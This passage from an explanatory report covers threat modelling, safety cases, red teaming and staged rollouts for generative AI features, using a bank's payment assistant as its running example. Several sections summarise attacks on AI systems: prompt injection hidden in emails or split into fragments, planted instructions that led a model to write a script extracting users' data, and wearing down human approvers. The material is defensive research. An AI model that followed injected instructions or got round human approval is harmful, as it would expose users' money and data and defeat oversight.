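| Denial of service | Thousands of penny payments fill the model's input, so it can't answer questions |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining powers) | A stranger who can only send money gets the assistant to send some back |

This method is harder to apply to generative AI. In conventional software, an arrow labelled "explanation of a transaction" carries a known kind of data. If a model generates the explanation, the arrow could carry any text, including a false statement or a web address containing the customer's balance. A defence may also stop the same attack nine times and fail the tenth, so the team can't just mark a threat as fixed. And STRIDE is designed for attacks, so none of its six categories covers the customer who pays her plumber twice.

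### What the adapted methods add

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) gives the six categories new meanings for AI. Tampering means poisoning a model or its training data, information disclosure means recovering training data through repeated questions, and elevation of privilege means getting past the model's safety training. The paper also adds "probabilistic trust boundaries" to the diagram to mark where a defence works only some of the time. The bank should add these meanings to the old ones instead of replacing them. It buys its model from a supplier, so it has little control over poisoned training data, but it still has to guard against a thief who changes a payee's account number.

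The researchers tried the framework on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They identified instructions hidden in emails as a serious risk. They ran 50 attacks three times each, and 80% succeeded. Attacks that split an instruction into fragments succeeded most often, at 90%, which is a concern for a bank whose assistant reads payment references. After the researchers stripped formatting from the emails and put markers around their text, the overall success rate fell to 15%.

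That fall measures how well the two defences work, but it doesn't show that the framework helped. A team that already knew about prompt injection could have chosen both defences without it, and the researchers didn't compare their version with ordinary STRIDE. The remaining 15% would also be far too high for an assistant that could send money without further checks.

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, did compare methods. They applied three that researchers had designed for AI to a small company's real product, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They then checked the results against ten threats to language-model applications listed by OWASP, a software security organisation. One didn't apply to this product. These are the other nine:

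| Threat | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Found | Found | Found |
| Poisoned data or models | Found | Found | Found |
| Runaway use of computing power | Found | Found | Found |
| Weaknesses in suppliers' components | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
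| Giving the model too much power to act | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Leaks of the model's standing instructions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Even together, the three methods missed five of the nine threats. Two of those, misinformation and too much power to act, are central risks for the bank's assistant. The researchers counted a threat as found only when it clearly matched OWASP's category, so a more lenient reader might count a few more. The gaps are still unsurprising, because each method comes with a catalogue of threats and analysts mostly find what is in it.

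Seven of the company's developers read the results and rated ThreatFinderAI, the only method with its own software, highest. One said of data leaking through cloud services, "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The developers hadn't used the methods themselves, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well the methods would work if they applied them.

Privacy has its own checklist, LINDDUN, which covers threats such as linking data about a person or failing to inform them. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) extends it, drawing on a review of published research and a trial of the checklist on a chatbot that answers employees' questions about matters such as holidays. The trial revealed 127 threats. The additions to the checklist include invented personal data that people treat as true, and interference with personal decisions.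 For example, the chatbot might tell an employee that her holiday was approved and later deny having said so, and a bank's assistant could do the same with a payment.

The researchers then applied the extended version to an assistant that books travel and writes messages. They found 98 threats, but only nine relied on the additions. Their analysis left out the parts of the product unrelated to AI, so this result suggests that the original categories cover most privacy threats from generative features, if analysts know how those features work. The result doesn't show how much the extension helped, because nobody analysed the assistant with the original checklist.

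None of these studies applied both STPA and a threat modelling method to the same product. The case for using both is that analysts start with unsafe commands in STPA and with attackers in threat modelling.

### Recording what changed

The bank also needs a record of how the new app differs from the old one. An impact assessment is organised around people and data, and in Europe and the UK it may have to include a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). For the assistant, it would record that the model's supplier now receives customers' transactions and that the bank stores their questions. It would also have to cover people who don't use the app. For example, if a woman repays her brother with the reference "clinic fees", his bank's assistant may send her name and those words to the supplier.

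A *safety case* is organised around an argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain that it uses evidence to argue that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Because a safety case is tied to one use and setting, a case for the old app can't simply carry over to the new one. The bank would have to go through its claims:

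| Claim about the old app | Status once the assistant arrives |
|---|---|
| The payment system sends exactly the amount the customer approved | Still holds, if the assistant uses the same payment system |
| Customers see held payments before they pay again | False, because the assistant bypasses that screen |
| Strangers cannot influence whom a customer pays | Needs new evidence, because the assistant reads text from strangers |
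| Customers understand their transactions | Needs new evidence, because they may read only the assistant's explanation |

The second row shows the main advantage of this format. If somebody had written that claim down for the old app, the team would have noticed the problem before launch. Few consumer apps have a safety case, though, so a team would usually have to reconstruct the claims by asking which features of the old design protect people, even by accident.

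Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for writing safety cases mainly to justify releasing a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided to do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A product team with a launch date does face the risk he describes. One remedy is for somebody outside the team to try to refute each claim.

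### The limits of analysis on paper

Leveson and Thomas write that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. They may be right, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances that make an action unsafe, such as a payment being on hold, before they can prevent the hazard. An invented example also makes the method look better than it is, because its author already knows where the fault is. In a real bank, the people most likely to think of held payments work in the fraud department or answer customers' calls, so they should take part in the analysis.

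Results also depend on who does the analysis. Rismani, Shelby and their co-authors warn that the hazards they identified would change with the assumptions behind the analysis. Risk scores also depend on the analyst's judgment. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and call a score of 20 or more critical. If one analyst rates the likelihood of a maximum-impact attack as 4 and another rates it as 3, the attack scores 20 with the first analyst but 15 with the second, which is only "high". The scoring of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants had a similar weakness.

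A company can use the disagreement to estimate how many scenarios have been missed, by having two teams work separately. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Suppose one team finds 20 scenarios, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are 30 in total. The teams have listed 25 between them, so about five are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the same obscure scenarios.

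The work also takes time. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies its cost, not its value, as the main obstacle to wider use. For the image tool, each analysis took 10 to 12 hours, so all six took roughly 60 to 72 hours, not counting interviews with eight developers and workshops with 15 artists. That is a modest amount of time for a feature that can move customers' money, but too much for a new button. Language models can speed up such analysis. *ASTRIDE* (2025), for example, automates threat modelling for AI agents. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* points out that such tools can introduce errors, and applies STPA to the tools themselves.

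The hardest objection is that nobody can fully specify what a language model will write. The bank can state exactly when its payment system must refuse a duplicate payment, and a program can enforce that rule. The bank can also require the assistant to explain transactions accurately, but no program can reliably check every explanation. If the assistant tells a customer that she has cancelled a subscription when she has only paused it, the next charge will not break any payment rule. Analysis on paper can identify that hazard, but the bank has to run the assistant to learn how often it makes this mistake, and watch customers use it to learn how many notice the mistake.

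## Testing the combined product with users and attackers

Once the bank's assistant is running, the product team can attack it, plant errors in its answers to see which ones customers catch, and release it to a small group first.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort safety tests into three layers. *Capability* tests examine the AI system itself, including its output and filters. *Human interaction* tests examine what happens when people use it. *Systemic impact* tests examine its effects on something larger, such as the economy, public trust in the media or the care that a hospital provides. The bank could use all three:

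| Layer | What the bank could learn | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often the assistant calls a paused subscription cancelled | Whether customers believe it |
| Human interaction | How many customers notice, and how many would have noticed in the old app | What happens when millions of people stop reading their transactions |
| Systemic impact | Whether shops face more disputed charges, or fraud goes unnoticed for longer | Which feature of the design is responsible |

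Even the capability tests should run through the finished app. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues put 401 benchmark questions to one OpenAI model through ChatGPT's website and through the programming interface, with and without web search, running each combination three times. With search off, the website's answers were slightly less accurate on both benchmarks. Switching search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Depending on the condition, answers were inconsistent across the three runs for up to 21% of the questions, so the assistant may later fail a question it has passed once.

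Few published evaluations test more than a model's capabilities. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, report that 85.6% of evaluations covered capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, found the same imbalance among more than 200 evaluations published by December 2023.

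Those counts are three years old. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger survey, covering 186 developers' release reports and 248 later sources, but it does not update the counts because it left out effects on people and society that depend on how a company uses the model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives a rough indication that the gap remains, reporting that only 6% of academic papers and 4% of corporate ones dealt with high-risk areas after release. Companies may run many more user tests than they publish. A study with people also takes more work than a set of questions, so 9.1% of the tests could represent a larger share of the effort.

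### One application, three different scores

The US standards agency NIST has tried several kinds of test on the same applications. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. *Model testing* used a fixed list of prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules, and in *field testing*, people used it for an ordinary task. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

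| | Travel planner | TV guide that should avoid spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns with each other, because the applications and tasks differ. Compared with the other tests in the same column, the fixed prompts made the travel planner look safer and the meal planner look much riskier. But NIST used only five prompts for travel and eight for meals, so a few answers could have changed these scores a lot.

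The TV guide scored worst in field testing because its users rated it badly, at 5.00, while the expert annotators gave it 3.58 in the same testing. For the other two applications, users saw less risk than the experts did. A company that relies on only one group's ratings could therefore miss problems that the other group would notice.

### Attacking the finished product

*Product red teaming* means attacking a product with its logins, files, plugins and screens in place. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team does this. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Apps and features made up 45% of these, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*.

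Some of the failures had little to do with the model. One product processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the server to contact internal systems outsiders should not be able to reach. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

Other attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, testers used prompts in less common languages to find out which internal functions a product could run. They then planted instructions that led the model to write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. This suits a host product because an attack may involve parts built by several teams.

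The paper's case studies give limited support to this emphasis on the whole system. The paper traces four of the five to the model. In one of these, the model usually refused dangerous requests in text but often complied when the instructions appeared in a picture. Only the video case comes entirely from the surrounding software. Five selected examples can't show which kind of failure is more common, and the paper doesn't break down all its findings by cause.

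Newer evidence comes from Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on another twelve months of attacks on deployed agents. Testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In several operations, they needed nothing from the user after the agent had started. Microsoft writes that tests of the model alone will not reveal such chains of events. The paper describes the frequency of successful attacks only in words such as "very high", so outsiders can't compare the risk with that of other products.

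One of its recommendations is that software should write the approval request from the action itself, because the agent's description may be misleading. At the bank, the customer would then see the actual account number, even if a thief's invoice had led the assistant to identify the payee as her plumber.

Red teams have to check an agent's actions as well as its text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when the product's records can't explain an attack, the team count that gap as a second finding. This is sensible because the company would struggle to investigate the same attack after launch.

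The test set-up can hide failures too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an October 2024 exercise in which volunteers at a security conference used a special testing interface to attack office software that used generative models. Such an interface makes results easier to collect, but testing through it could miss a flaw like EchoLeak, where the program that displayed the assistant's answer also sent the stolen data.

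### Planting errors and changing the label

Red teams can show that a product fails, but not how many ordinary users would catch the failure. To measure that, the bank needs to run a study that plants errors in the product's output and counts how many users notice them. In one such study, primary care doctors missed most of the mistakes in drafted replies.

The planted errors should come from the assistant's real mistakes. The bank could run the assistant on several thousand past transactions, collect the errors and choose some that differ in severity and in how easy they are to spot. The selection should include omissions, such as an answer that leaves out a held payment. The bank should also keep errors fairly rare, since people check more when mistakes are common.

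Participants should use the bank's real screens, with its logo and usual warning, to complete a realistic task. It is better to record what they do, such as whether they approve a second payment to the plumber, than to ask them "Is this answer correct?", because that question would prompt the check that the study is meant to measure.

To separate trust in the bank from the quality of the text, a second group should see identical answers on identical screens under a neutral name. Both groups need correct answers as well as wrong ones. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

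| Share of answers that participants act on | Bank's brand | Neutral label | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Correct answers | 95% | 92% | 3 points |

Here, the brand accounts for 15 of the 70 points. The other 55 would remain under any name, because the text is convincing or people don't check. A warning that reduced reliance on wrong and correct answers equally would make customers more suspicious but no better at finding errors. To measure marginal risk, the bank also needs a third group using the old app without an assistant, which would show how many of these mistakes customers make anyway.

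#### What label experiments have found

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) shows why the text and its label have to vary separately. Participants read health information by people and by a language model, under labels that were sometimes false. Their average trust scores were:

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written by people | 3.67 | 3.56 |
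| Written by a language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Participants trusted the model's text more than the other text under either label, and they trusted each text less when it was labelled as AI. If all the labels had been true, the model's text would have scored only 0.11 higher, at 3.78 against 3.67. The real difference between the texts was about twice that, but the AI label lowered trust in the model's text and so offset half of it.

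Other experiments have produced conflicting results about how much labels matter. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that disclosing the use of AI reduced trust across 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also reports that an AI label makes content seem less accurate, but with limited wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about its author. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much participants changed their opinions, how accurate they thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

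The disagreement may come partly from what researchers measure. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes the 13 experiments as measuring trust in the people and organisations that use AI. Someone can think less of an author and still accept the argument, which is another reason for the bank to record payments instead of opinions.

None of these labels was a host product's brand. The old experiment with search engines' logos came closer, but it had only 32 participants and could not establish an effect. If each person saw one wrong answer, the bank would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the invented gap between 70% and 55%, and about 1,500 in each group for a gap of 5 points. Showing each person several wrong answers would reduce these numbers, but not proportionally, because a careless participant tends to be careless every time.

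### Releasing the feature in stages

In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a feature to growing groups of users and decides after each stage whether to continue. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests modeling field tests on drug testing, because drug researchers run a series of studies in increasingly realistic conditions.

The bank might give the assistant to a random 1% of customers and compare them with another random 1% who keep the old app. Random selection matters because volunteers can differ from other users, as Snap's young subscribers did. The bank should compare duplicate payments, missed bills and the time customers take to report fraud. Customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for these measures because customers may be happy with an assistant that has misinformed them.

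The bank should also write its *stopping rules* before the first stage. A single payment that no customer approved could be enough to switch the feature off. For duplicate payments, which also happen in the old app, the rule could be a predetermined difference between the groups. A team that writes the rule later will be tempted to explain away bad results. But repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Even if the assistant were harmless, twenty independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Drug trials use stricter limits for repeated checks, and the bank could do the same for minor harms.

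Each stage has to last long enough for harm to appear. A customer who wrongly believes she has cancelled a subscription may find out only when the next monthly charge arrives, so a two-week trial would miss many of these mistakes.

The comparison covers only what the bank thought to measure. Customer reports can reveal problems the bank didn't anticipate, especially if the app makes it easy to attach the assistant's answer and records which version produced it. People without an account also need a way to report problems. Even then, receiving few reports is weak evidence of safety, because customers can't report errors they haven't noticed.

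#### Harms that a small trial misses

Attackers may ignore a feature that only 1% of customers have, then study it closely once everyone has it. Trends can also change how people use a feature, as happened with Grok's images.

On a social network, a feature can also harm the comparison group, the users who don't have it. If only some users can alter photos, the others still see the altered pictures and may appear in them, so comparing the two groups would make the feature look safer than it is. X could have compared whole countries instead, although posts cross borders and countries differ in other ways.

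Some effects are too small to see in any one user and, as Weidinger and colleagues note, may become clear only in the wider system. Google could test AI Overviews thoroughly on searchers and still learn nothing about the publishers who lose visitors. To find such harms, a company has to identify before launch who besides users the feature could affect, and measure what happens to them.

### How much a clean test proves

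If the bank runs 10,000 tests and finds no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be above zero. Call that rate *p*. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For a product with 100 million uses a day, the bound allows:

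| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 30,000 failures a day. The bound also assumes that the tests would catch every failure. If the software that grades the answers detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

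A more serious problem is that the tests may not be independent. Testers often produce 10,000 prompts by rewording far fewer questions, perhaps 200 questions in 50 versions each. If all versions of a question pass or fail together, the bank has effectively run only 200 tests, and the bound rises to 1.5%, or 1.5 million failures a day. Even a correlation of 0.1 between versions makes the 10,000 tests equivalent to about 1,700 and raises the bound to roughly 0.18%. The bank can't estimate this correlation from a test with no failures, so it should use more questions and fewer versions of each. Repeating a question is still useful for finding inconsistent answers.

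The tests must also resemble real use. No formula can correct for questions missing from the sample, such as the odd ones people typed when AI Overviews launched.

Attackers make the calculation even less reassuring because they choose their inputs deliberately. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to plant instructions that would cause harm without the user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Participants had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation, which a real attacker might not see, but a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500.

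Attackers can also reuse attacks that have worked before. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the success rate of a selected set of attacks from an earlier competition approached 100% for most models within ten tries. The selection makes this a harsh test, but real attackers can also choose which attacks to reuse.

#### Forecasting rare failures

A company can get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt produces a harmful output, even if the model refuses when they try it. They then measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise as they add prompts, and extend that trend to a much larger number of prompts.

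In one study of misuse, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but an error of that size could mean 30,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. The method also assumes that prompts after launch come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt. It is most useful as a warning that failures may appear after launch even if testing found none.

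### Testing on the public

A staged rollout is an experiment on people who may not know they are part of one. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, an app's users may have agreed only to its general terms, and the people in their photos or messages have not agreed to anything. The best defence of a staged rollout is that an immediate launch would expose more people to risk and teach the company less. This defence fails if a safer test could have answered the same question. A bank, for example, should check for duplicate payments in test accounts before it puts customers' money at risk, and it should never plant errors in the live app.

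Leaving vulnerable people out of early stages protects them, but the company then learns less about the users it could harm most. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that models' answers were consistently less safe for highly vulnerable users. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to teenagers therefore eventually has to test whether it is safe for them. It could start with invented teenage users, then run a small supervised study with the consent of the teenagers and their parents. Testers also need protection. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend mental health support for red team members who see disturbing material, and a way to step back from the work.

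The methods complement each other, and the ones that come closest to real use put more people at risk:

| Method | Risks it can find | Cost | Blind spots | Risk to people during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis on paper, such as STPA and STRIDE | Unsafe interactions and routes for attack | Experts' time, often days | How often failures happen, and anything the analysts don't think of | None |
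| Tests of the model alone | Dangerous abilities and typical errors | Low if the developer shares its results | Whatever the product adds | Very low |
| Automated tests of the finished product | Wrong answers and forbidden actions, with rates | Moderate, and repeated after updates | Rare failures, new attacks and users' reactions | Low with test accounts |
| Product red teaming | Attacks that combine the model, software and permissions | Skilled testers, again after major changes | How common failures are, and attacks nobody tried | Disturbing material, or leaks if testers use real data |
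| Seeded-error study with a neutral label | Errors that users miss, and the brand's share of the blame | Hundreds or thousands of participants | Habits that form over months, and errors nobody planted | Participants may believe an error unless researchers correct it afterwards |
| Staged rollout with a comparison group | Real harm to users beyond that of the old product | A slower launch and careful measurement | Very rare or delayed harm, full-scale effects and many harms to non-users | Real harm, often without specific consent |
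| Incident reports after launch | Surprises, including harm to non-users | Permanent staff | Harm that victims don't notice or report | The harm has already happened |
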